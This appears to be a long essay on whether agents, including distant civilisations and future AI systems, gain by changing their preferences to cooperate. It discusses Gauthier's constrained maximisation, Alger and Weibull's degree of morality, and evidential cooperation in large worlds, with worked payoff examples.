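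If both players adopt the collective utility function, neither wants to betray a cooperating partner, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If only one adopts it, the other will still defect. The player who adopted it knows this and defects too, so both get 1. When both expect to cooperate after the change, a player who refuses to change gets 1 instead of 5.

Changing preferences makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is a third outcome in which each player cooperates half the time. The post values this outcome at 2.5, which is correct under the new utility functions. But the original functions determine whether the change was worthwhile, and under those the outcome is worth 3.

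This distaste gives a player no reason to cooperate with a defector. But a player who adopted the collective function, and so maximised the sum of both original payoffs, would cooperate whatever the other did. An opponent who saw this and kept her own function would defect and get 6. Visible preferences therefore protect an agent only if they distinguish between cooperators and defectors, or if others reward her for having them.

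The post conjectures that nobody can gain by changing her values in a way that hurts the other player. That holds in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in general. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) cites a 1987 result by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd about firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. The owner of such a firm can earn more by paying the manager for sales as well as profits, if the rival knows about the contract. For example, if the price is 12 minus total output and each unit costs 3 to make, two profit-maximising managers produce 3 units each and their firms earn 9 each. If one manager also gets a bonus of 2.25 per unit, she produces 4.5 and her rival cuts back to 2.25. Her firm's profit, before deducting the bonus, rises to about 10.1, while the rival's falls to about 5.1. If both managers get this bonus, each firm earns only about 5.6 before deducting it.

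*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's actual payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of its effect on how others play. This supports Frank's idea that an agent can gain by wanting something other than its own payoff, but it doesn't imply that the useful distortion makes the agent kinder to others.

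### Gauthier's condition

Philosophers know the question from Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who accepts that making an agreement can be rational but asks why keeping it should be. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, answers by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for herself. A constrained maximiser gives that up for a fair joint outcome, but only with people she believes share her disposition.

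Gauthier first considers transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes two opposing arguments that Gauthier considers for this case. Gauthier rejects the one that concludes straightforward maximisation is better and accepts the other. The choice between them depends on whether one may hold the other players' behaviour fixed. If one may, the straightforward maximiser gains by exploiting whoever cooperates. But when agents are transparent, cooperators recognise her and don't cooperate with her, so she can't exploit them.

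Real people are neither transparent nor opaque, and Gauthier calls them translucent. He scales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and the sucker's payoff is 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u*″ and mutual defection *u*′, with 1 > *u*″ > *u*′ > 0. Three probabilities describe the population:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers.
- *p* is the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
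- *q* is the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator, and so gets the sucker's payoff.

In every other meeting both players defect and get *u*′. A constrained maximiser gains *u*″ − *u*′ over that in a fraction *rp* of her meetings and loses *u*′ in a fraction (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected payoff is

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximiser exploits someone in a fraction *rq* of her meetings, so she expects

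*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The constrained maximiser does better if *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit cooperators, and the second reflects the risk of getting the sucker's payoff. With *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3, the payoffs match those of a game in which each player keeps $1 or gives the other $2. The right-hand side then simplifies to 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

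| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a defector. For example, if they recognise each other with probability *p* = 0.8 and fall for a defector with probability *q* = 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects a utility of 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser 0.40.

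With these numbers, straightforward maximisers have a reason to imitate constrained ones, which is the main practical objection to Gauthier's argument. If imitation raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3, the constrained maximiser's expectation falls to about 0.42 and the straightforward maximiser's rises to about 0.43. If constrained maximisers become more suspicious in response, they will also turn away more of their own kind, which lowers *p*. Frank's blush helps because it is hard to suppress and much harder to fake than a declaration of good intentions.

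The condition also takes the share of cooperators as given. If *r* is 0, a constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with and loses something whenever a defector deceives her, so no single member of a population of defectors has a reason to change. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works for one rational agent entering a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational agents meet and each chooses a disposition strategically, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

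Translucency may still explain some of what people do. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses it to explain why people in experiments cooperate even when defecting would earn them more money. A player who fears that others will detect her decision to defect has a selfish reason not to defect.

### When nobody can see the change

A preference can spread without anyone choosing it. In the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Alger and Weibull trace to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. A preference can therefore survive because of how others respond to it, even if the people who have it never think about strategy.

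Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that preferences that take other people's payoffs into account may displace purely selfish ones when people can observe each other's preferences and interact in subgroups. When people can't observe each other's preferences, selfish preferences are stable in a large set of environments. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion in 2007, also for people who meet at random. According to Alger and Weibull, they found that when preferences are unobservable, stable ones lead to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the original material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

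The two-stage game shows why it matters so much whether players can observe each other's preferences. Suppose both players are supposed to acquire the distaste for betrayal, but neither can check whether the other has. If one player secretly keeps her original utility function, her partner can't see this and still cooperates, so she defects and gets 6 instead of 5.

### Matching with one's own kind

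Unobservable preferences can still favour cooperation if people who share a preference meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. It is the probability that someone with a new preference meets another person who has it, minus the probability that someone without the preference meets a person who has it, as the share of people with the preference approaches zero. Correlation strength has the same form, with choices in place of preferences.

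σ is 1/2 between siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. A child with a very rare preference almost certainly got it from only one parent, and a full sibling has an even chance of inheriting it from the same parent. Alger and Weibull also consider students who go into business together. If forty students in an average class of a hundred take up a new idea about business ethics, and half of all graduates choose a partner from their own class, σ is about 0.2.

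Alger and Weibull then ask which preferences resist all others under such matching. Under mild technical conditions, the answer is a mixture of selfishness and a concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike. If π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, someone with these preferences maximises

(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The number κ is a person's degree of morality. At 0 she is the selfish agent of economic theory, and at 1 she follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as she could want everyone to act. Natural selection favours the degree of morality that equals σ.

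In a donation game between two people, where cooperating means giving up *c* so that the other gets *b*, this leads to a simple rule. Cooperating lowers one's payoff by *c* if the other's choice is fixed and raises it by *b* − *c* if both make the same choice. The weighted sum of the two effects is

(1 − κ) × (−*c*) + κ × (*b* − *c*) = κ*b* − *c*,

so a person with degree of morality κ cooperates when κ*b* is greater than *c*. Since κ evolves to equal σ, siblings cooperate if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and half-siblings if it is more than four times the cost.

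Suppose almost everyone defects, σ is 1/2 and *b* is three times *c*. Most people end up with *c*. Someone with a rare preference for cooperating gives up *c*, but half the time she meets another such person and receives 3*c*, so she averages 1.5*c*. Her preference therefore spreads, even though nobody can see it.

The rule is less sharp when the gain from defecting depends on the other's choice. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a lone defector gets 7, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each and a lone cooperator gets 2. People defect if κ is at most 1/4 and cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between they randomise, cooperating two-thirds of the time at κ = 1/2. If σ is below 1/4 in this game, selfish people and people with the evolved degree of morality behave identically, so selection favours neither.

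Kantian concern differs from adopting a collective function. The collective function adds up payoffs, so it is closer to altruism, which counts the other person's payoff as part of one's own utility. In the donation game, an altruist who gives the other's payoff a weight of α cooperates when α*b* exceeds *c*, so she behaves like the Kantian. Their behavior differs when a good outcome requires people to do different things.

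In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two people each choose one of two actions and get nothing if they choose the same one. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses the first action. If she is a thorough Kantian, she picks each action half the time, because that would be best if everyone did it. She then gets 0.5 on average and her host gets 1. A selfish or altruistic visitor chooses the second action, so she gets 1 and her host gets 2. The natives would therefore rather meet a selfish visitor than a Kantian. The art lover and the suffering reducer also have to act differently to help each other, so a preference for acting as everyone should act may serve them badly unless it applies to policies rather than single acts.

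### What is left for distant agents

Distant agents can't see cues such as blushing, so they can't recognise each other's dispositions. A constrained maximiser among them therefore has to treat cooperators and defectors alike. If she trusts everyone, *p* and *q* are both 1, so their ratio is 1. This fails Gauthier's condition, which requires a ratio above (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′). That threshold is always greater than 1 because exploiting someone yields more utility than mutual cooperation. If she trusts nobody, she behaves exactly like a straightforward maximiser.

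Alger and Weibull's result doesn't fill the gap, since distant agents never meet and nothing matches them with others who share their preferences. Even among people who do meet, the result explains why a preference spreads but doesn't give an individual a reason to acquire it, because a defector who became moral overnight would still have the same partners.

There remains correlation between decisions, and here the mathematics of *Homo Moralis* suggests that a changed preference is redundant. Suppose an evidential reasoner with purely selfish preferences thinks there is a probability σ that the other player will make the same choice as she does, and that otherwise the other plays *y* regardless. By playing *x* she then expects

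(1 − σ) × π(*x*, *y*) + σ × π(*x*, *x*).

This is what someone with a degree of morality σ maximises. In the donation game, both players cooperate when σ*b* is greater than *c*, which is the break-even condition for two agents.

An agent that acts on correlations and also acquires the moral preference counts the same consideration twice. If the correlation strength and the degree of morality are both 0.4, her reasons for cooperating combine to

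0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64,

and she cooperates whenever the benefit is more than about 1.6 times the cost. By her original function she should do so only above 2.5 times. With a benefit of 2*c*, each act of cooperation therefore costs her 0.2*c* on average.

Deciding to change one's preferences could be evidence that distant agents are changing theirs, but deciding to follow a cooperative policy is the same kind of evidence. In Giles's example, both decisions lead to a loss of 7 at home and a gain of 1.1 for each other civilisation that switches. Changing one's preferences may even be weaker evidence, because many agents that cannot rewrite their own goals can still adopt a cooperative policy, and an agent's decision to rewrite its goals is less informative about them.

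An irreversible change also removes the chance to correct a mistake. With Giles's scores, a switch is worth 1.1 on average to an agent if 10% of its correlates share its values, and −1.6 if 40% do. Suppose it is 80% confident in the lower figure and will find out which is right before much of the cost has fallen due. If it and its correlates follow a policy they can abandon, each correlate is worth

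0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.88.

If they have changed their goals for good, each is worth

0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.56.

The agent loses more than a third of the value of cooperating because it can't respond to what it learns. A billion correlates would make the loss larger.

A change that is technically reversible has nearly the same drawback. After the change, the agent judges everything by its new function, including the proposal to restore the old one. If the new function gives art half the weight, the agent will count the resulting loss of art as a reason against restoring the old one. The agent could include a condition in the new function, for example that the weights revert if its original values turn out to be common among its correlates, but it can do this only for mistakes it foresees.

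### Does a changed preference secure follow-through?

Besides attracting partners, the tastes Frank describes make a person do later what she would otherwise avoid. Distant agents might need this too. An agent that intends to be updateless may still be tempted to abandon its policy when it gets bad news, and may give in. If it has come to value the other side's goals, it no longer has that temptation to resist.

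Alger and Weibull describe a case in which moral preferences lead people to give without needing a promise or a plan. Chance makes one of two people rich and the other poor, and the rich one can give some of her money to the other. Suppose they have 10 and 2, and each person's utility is the logarithm of her wealth. A selfish person gives nothing once she knows she is rich. Someone with a degree of morality of 1 gives 4, which leaves both with 6, and someone with a degree of 1/2 gives 2. These last two people each give the amount that their own mixture of selfishness and morality favoured before chance assigned the roles.

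Philosophers disagree about whether agents who keep their old preferences could follow through as reliably as agents who change them. Parfit (2001) explains that, on Gauthier's account, an act can be rational because it expresses a disposition that was best for the agents to have, even if they know that the act is worse for them. Parfit contrasts this with the standard view, which judges each act by its own expected benefit. On that view, acquiring a disposition can be beneficial even though acting on it would be irrational.

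MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the two steps of Gauthier's argument, that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate and that, once one has it, it is rational to act on it. The second step is the doubtful one. MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* explores whether an agent could avoid this doubt by rationally changing her own preferences. If she comes to want to cooperate with others who are similarly disposed, cooperating maximises her utility by her new preferences, and she can keep the standard view of rational choice. This repairs the second step but leaves open whether the change serves her original goals.

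The cake maker example gives an idea of how much follow-through is worth. Under equal weights, agent 1 sends its cake away when the machine makes vanilla, and agent 2 does so when it makes strawberry. Suppose that each of them, on learning that it has lost, follows through with probability *f* and otherwise keeps its cake. Agent 1 then expects

0.5 × (2 + 2.4*f*) + 0.5 × (1 − *f*) = 1.5 + 0.7*f*.

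The expected utility is 2.2 if they always follow through and 1.5 if they never do. If they follow through 90% of the time, it is 2.13, so changing their preferences to make follow-through certain adds only 0.07.

However, agent 1 may discover before it presses a button that agent 2 reasons quite differently and will keep its cake whatever the flavour. With its original preferences, agent 1 can then keep its own cake too and average 1.5, whereas with altered preferences it still sends vanilla cake away and averages 1. Changing preferences is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a discovery is below about 12% at 90% reliability, or below about 41% at 50% reliability.

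An agent that badly lacks resolve but is confident in its estimates could thus have a reason to alter itself. Distant agents are more likely to be in the opposite position. They know very little about each other's values and decisions, so they have much left to learn. In a large universe, they also often have an ordinary evidential reason to follow through, because other agents who lost out and reason as they do face the same choice.

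## What can an agent do short of full adoption?

An agent that doubts the case for the collective utility function can still partly adopt it. The simplest way is to give other agents' goals less weight than its own.

### Partial weights

In the two-agent game, an agent does better by cooperating when the benefit multiplied by the correlation strength exceeds the loss. An agent following this rule makes the same choices as one that multiplies the other's utility by the correlation strength and adds the result to its own. At a correlation strength of 0.6, it counts each unit of utility the other receives as 0.6 units of its own.

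If agents can choose how much to give, a lower weight also limits what they can lose. Suppose again that the art lover and the suffering reducer have one unit of resources each, and that each agent's utility is the square root of the total the two spend on that agent's goal. Without compromise, each gets a utility of 1.

| Weight on the other's goal | Share of resources given | Gain if both give | Loss if only one gives |
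| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Half weight keeps most of the gain from full compromise but risks only slightly more than a third of the loss. If the correlation strength is 0.5, half weight is also the best choice, with an expected gain of about 0.12, compared with 0.06 from equal weights.

With many correlated agents, this discount is usually far too large. Suppose a thousand distant agents share an agent's goal, a thousand others have a different goal, and the correlation strength with each of them is 0.01. Each agent can give up *c* of value by its own goal to produce *b* for the other goal. If the agent does this, it should expect 10 more agents from each group to do the same. Its goal gains 10*b* from the other group and loses 11*c* from its own sacrifice and those of the 10 like-minded agents. The exchange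 is worthwhile if *b* is more than 1.1 times *c*, so the right weight for the other goal is about 0.91. An agent that used a weight of 0.01 would refuse to give up 1 to produce 50 for the other goal, although the exchange would bring it a net gain of 489 on average.

Halving both correlations raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 1.2, because it removes five givers from each side. Stronger correlation with like-minded agents matters much more. If that correlation is 0.03, the agent loses 31*c* and gains 10*b*, so the weight falls to about a third, and it would still be about a third with a million agents on each side.

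Oesterheld infers from the two-agent case that an agent benefits more from helping agents it correlates with more strongly, but he leaves open whether this holds in larger groups. He asks whether superrational agents would form clusters by strength of correlation, especially if correlations are strongest among agents with the same values. Members of such a cluster would have little to trade with each other.

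An agent that gives another goal a weight of only 0.3 should still look for the most effective way to promote that goal, since a careless choice is evidence that others will be careless when they help the agent.

### Rules of thumb

Nobody has the numbers to calculate these weights for real distant agents. Oesterheld thinks people could still obtain many of the benefits, because most people's intuitions about fairness are good enough for everyday negotiations. A formal solution wouldn't be sufficient anyway, since people can't formally describe even their own goals. He suggests the following rules, in order of how much they demand:

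1. If something is mildly useful to you and very valuable to another prominent value system, let the other have it. Don't harm other prominent values for a comparatively small gain.
2. When a rare chance arises to promote values that are usually hard to promote, consider giving it extra attention.
3. If cooperators are about evenly divided on an issue, treat the two sides as cancelling out.
4. Try to benefit many value systems at once, and put less effort into issues that matter only to a few.
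5. Try to increase the total gains rather than your own share.
6. In every decision, favour the prominent values that have the most at stake.
7. Ask whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same decision.

An agent can let others have what it barely needs without changing its plans much. But if it always favours the values with the most at stake, it has nearly adopted the collective utility function.

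The rule about divided issues comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2008 proposal that charities for and against gun control redirect some of their spending to a cause both support. If one side spends 60 and the other 40, and their campaigns are equally effective, redirecting 40 from each leaves the balance unchanged and gives the common cause 80. Tomasik considers several possible reasons why such deals aren't more common. Each side may overrate its own campaign, and the less effective side may be unwilling to admit that it is less effective by redirecting more than the other. The organisations may also do other work, such as providing medical services, that the opposing campaign doesn't offset.

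Distant agents can't negotiate a ratio, but they can stop campaigning for their own values. Suppose someone cares more about suffering than most people do, and her civilisation's concern for it is about average. If she campaigns to increase that concern, her decision is evidence that agents who care less than average are campaigning against it elsewhere. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also gives moral advocacy as an example of something ECL might make ineffective. Oesterheld makes an exception for a civilisation whose values are far from the average among cooperators, because moving its values towards that average may benefit the cooperators overall. If she stops campaigning but her decision provides no evidence about her opponents' decisions, she loses whatever her campaign would have achieved and gains nothing in return.

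In the CLR post, Gloor calls rules like these "cooperation heuristics". He wants people to choose the heuristics that would produce the largest gains, fairly divided, if everyone followed them. His tentative procedure for humans includes only value systems that have supporters on Earth. It weights each one by the number and influence of its supporters who take ECL seriously, then corrects for accidents of history, perhaps with surveys of moral intuitions. People then choose the work they are best suited for compared with others interested in ECL. They might also spend an hour each month on a randomly chosen value system and carry out any good idea that takes little effort.

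This procedure ignores the values of most possible aliens. Gloor replies that including more value systems leaves less attention for each, and that people are best at helping those they know well. A civilisation of aliens with unfamiliar values could serve the values it knows. Its efforts would benefit an agent only if the agent's own values have supporters in some of the civilisations it correlates with. Oesterheld offers some reason to expect variety elsewhere. If everyone on a planet had the same values, its inhabitants could reasonably give little weight to any other particular value system, but people on Earth already disagree widely. But Earth is one planet, and its disagreements don't show which values are common among an agent's correlates.

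### When a rule favours the person who follows it

Gloor is particularly worried about what he calls "superrationalizing", in which someone thinks she follows one rule but actually follows another. Her decision is evidence about agents who share her actual rule, so she may never get the gains she expected from the one she thought she was following.

He illustrates this with two imaginary value systems. Straightforwardists want what most other cooperators want, while Complicatedists have unusual priorities that are hard to understand. A Straightforwardist may settle for a quick look at what benefits most value systems because this shortcut serves her own values, but Complicatedists don't share that reason. A Complicatedist who fears neglect may devote most of her effort to Supercomplicatedism, which is even rarer, and expect others to take the same care over her values. But she takes this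 care because she belongs to a minority, and most other cooperators don't belong to one.

A careless rule can harm a minority even if every act under it appears beneficial. Suppose there are 90 Straightforwardist and 10 Complicatedist civilisations. Each civilisation can work on a popular project worth 6 to Straightforwardists and nothing to Complicatedists. Each Complicatedist civilisation can instead produce 5 for its own values. Five Straightforwardist civilisations also have an opportunity to produce 20 for Complicatedist values. The collective function gives both value systems equal weight.

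| Policy | Total for Straightforwardists | Total for Complicatedists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each civilisation pursues its own goals | 540 | 50 |
| All work on the popular project | 600 | 0 |
| Each chooses its best option by the collective function | 570 | 100 |

Work on the popular project always adds 6 to the collective total, so it always passes a check for whether an act is positive. If every agent makes only this check, the Complicatedists lose all they had. Both groups gain if the five civilisations with a rare opportunity notice it and use it. Gloor therefore wants the collective function to give extra weight to values that are hard to benefit.

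Complicatedists can also bring this loss on themselves by putting all their resources into the popular project and trusting that someone better placed will help them in return. Gloor objects that if even Complicatedists never look for rare opportunities, they can hardly expect Straightforwardists to look, since Straightforwardists benefit from the popular project. A similar problem arises if someone lets a lottery decide whether she will study an obscure value system but would ignore the result if she were selected.

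Gloor concludes that working on shared priorities is safer than relying on complicated exchanges, though the gains are smaller and Complicatedists benefit less. He also hopes that if people sincerely try to be impartial, their mistakes will be as likely to favour any given value system as to harm it. In the table, however, mistakes are not balanced, because a careless civilisation overlooks opportunities to help the minority but never overlooks the popular project.

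### Shared aims

Oesterheld gives a general reason to favour shared priorities. Suppose everyone in a group cares about justice, welfare and freedom, and each person also has concerns that the others don't share. They can gain by moving resources from the individual concerns to the shared ones, because those resources then serve everyone.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how large this gain can be even if people are mostly selfish. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people in a future society each own a distant galaxy. Each can use hers to simulate herself, which nobody else values, or to create flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each values the private good a thousand times as much as the shared good.

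If a galaxy devoted to the private good is worth 1 to its owner, a galaxy devoted to the shared good is worth 0.001 to each person. Everyone gets 1 if they all choose the private good. If they all choose the shared good, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

They would all gain if there were more than a thousand of them. By contrast, when two agents' utilities grow in proportion to resources, combining their different goals in each galaxy can at most double what they get. A hundredfold gain would require a way of using a galaxy that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

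The calculation assumes that everyone values the shared good, that the millionth galaxy adds as much value as the first, and that people can coordinate. Without coordination, each person still does best by keeping the private good while the others contribute to the shared one, which gives her 1 + 999,999 × 0.001, or 1,000.999.

Contracts don't reliably solve this problem. In one of Forethought's models, a thousand people value the shared good 1% as much as the private good, and each can sign a contract to pay $1 for the shared good if at least 90% sign. In an equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time, even though it would be worth $9 to each person if it did. Forethought considers taxation the most promising solution for people who share a government.

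Distant agents have no taxes or contracts, but correlated decisions could take their place. In the million-person example, suppose one person's decision has a correlation strength of 0.01 with each of the others'. If she switches to the shared good, she should expect about 10,000 others to switch too. Their switching brings her a benefit of 10, which is more than the 0.999 she gives up by switching herself.

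This works only if few of her correlates value the same private good. Forethought uses the ratio of correlated agents who share an agent's consensus values to those who share its private ones, ideally weighting each agent by its degree of correlation. In this example, the ratio has to be above 1,000. If 2,000 of a million perfectly correlated agents want the same private good as she does, the ratio is only 500. She would get 2,000 if they all chose their private goods and 1,000 if they all chose the shared one, so she should keep to the private good. If she cares only about her own consumption, nobody else shares that goal and the ratio is much higher. Forethought reports that its researchers disagree about how closely decision procedures and private values are correlated, which is the same dispute as the one over like-minded correlates.

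The result also depends on how people respond when their resources achieve more. Forethought notes that people today often seem to give a fixed share of their resources to shared causes, however much good those causes do. If their preferences have this form, coordination won't make them spend more on the shared good. Oesterheld adds that people may care almost only about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold, and that an agent with only private goals loses when resources move to shared ones.

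Agents must also choose which aim to share. A nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as a universal good would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people, since 1 billion × 100 is ten times 10 billion. Other groups may fund things she dislikes. Oesterheld observes that some causes with many supporters, such as particular religions or political movements, also have many opponents, so the collective function may not favour them.

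### Helping others cooperate

Some actions require much less knowledge of what distant agents value. Oesterheld suggests promoting ordinary cooperation between people on Earth who have different goals. Suppose two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An outsider who cares about neither group's goals, but thinks both sets of goals are equally common among distant cooperators, should add up the payoffs. The total is 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each group she persuades to cooperate adds 1.

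If she can persuade both groups, she doesn't need to know whose goals are more common elsewhere, because both groups do better. Persuading only one group can do harm. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, their total payoff with one cooperator would be 1, less than if both defected. An agreement between the two groups may also be worse for other value systems.

An outsider who promotes cooperation between two groups can skip much of the research that Jim Buhler thinks an agent would need before changing its behaviour, because she only has to know what the groups want, not rank their goals. But she still relies on some of her correlates having those goals, and if none do, her effort is wasted. A member of one of the groups risks less, because she benefits from the local agreement even if ECL is wrong.

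Oesterheld thinks a little general knowledge can also guide decisions. Extraterrestrials will presumably care less than humans about the Bible or the United States, but many may care about satisfying the preferences of others. This may be a reason to favour universal moral concerns over local loyalties, though the agent learns little from it about how its correlates differ from other extraterrestrials.

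### Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

An agent can also prepare others to make the decision later, when they know more. Oesterheld includes future AI systems among them, and considers work on how these systems reason about decision theory among the most promising interventions. An AI system that reasoned well could find a better compromise than its makers could, and could stop compromising if it discovered that there were no distant agents. If its makers instead programmed it to serve alien values directly, and the argument for ECL turned out to be wrong, the result would be much worse than if it had served only its makers' values.

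The makers' values still matter when a system defers in this way. Suppose a thousand equally powerful civilisations each build one such system, and all the systems adopt the same compromise. Each civilisation's values then determine about a thousandth of what all thousand systems pursue, which is as much influence as full control of one system. A civilisation that gives its system the wrong values therefore loses roughly as much as it would without cooperation, and possibly more because of the gains from trade.

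An agent can also prepare for better decisions by persuading more people to take part. If she convinces two equally capable people, she has already achieved twice what she could have by cooperating alone, though Oesterheld notes that she will eventually run out of people willing to listen. Persuasion also carries a risk, because if ECL is wrong, the people she convinced will make the same mistake.

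Successors may learn much more about which values are common in the universe, so deferring to them partly answers the objection from ignorance. But if nearly all their correlates share their values, as DiGiovanni's doubts suggest they might, successors could avoid a bad exchange but would have little to gain from a good one.

More knowledge can also undermine a compromise, as in the cake maker example, so research into who benefits can do harm if the agents haven't committed first. An agent could try to bind its successors before they do this research, but they would then be less able to correct its mistakes, which was one reason for leaving the decision to them. The agent also gains only if successors elsewhere cooperate, and its choice to defer may be weak evidence of whether they eventually will.

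The table below compares these policies, using numbers from the earlier examples where available. The losses are for one world. If an agent correlates only with agents who share its values, it should expect similar losses in their worlds too.

| Policy | Gain if correlation across values is real | Loss if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original function | None from trade | None |
| Give the other's goal half weight | 0.34, if both agents do so | 0.11 out of 1 |
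| Give both goals equal weight | 0.41, if both agents do so | 0.29 out of 1 |
| Follow rules of thumb | Part of the possible gain, with little for rare values if agents apply the rules carelessly | Many small sacrifices, and the effect of any campaign the agent abandons |
| Fund a shared good | An increase from 1 to 1,000, if all million people take part | A fall from 1 to 0.001, if nobody else takes part |
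| Promote ordinary cooperation | Help from distant agents who have either group's goals | The effort, minus any benefit from the local agreement |
| Leave the decision to successors | Later gains, if successors here and elsewhere find a good compromise and keep to it | The resources spent on preparing them, and whatever they give away by mistake |
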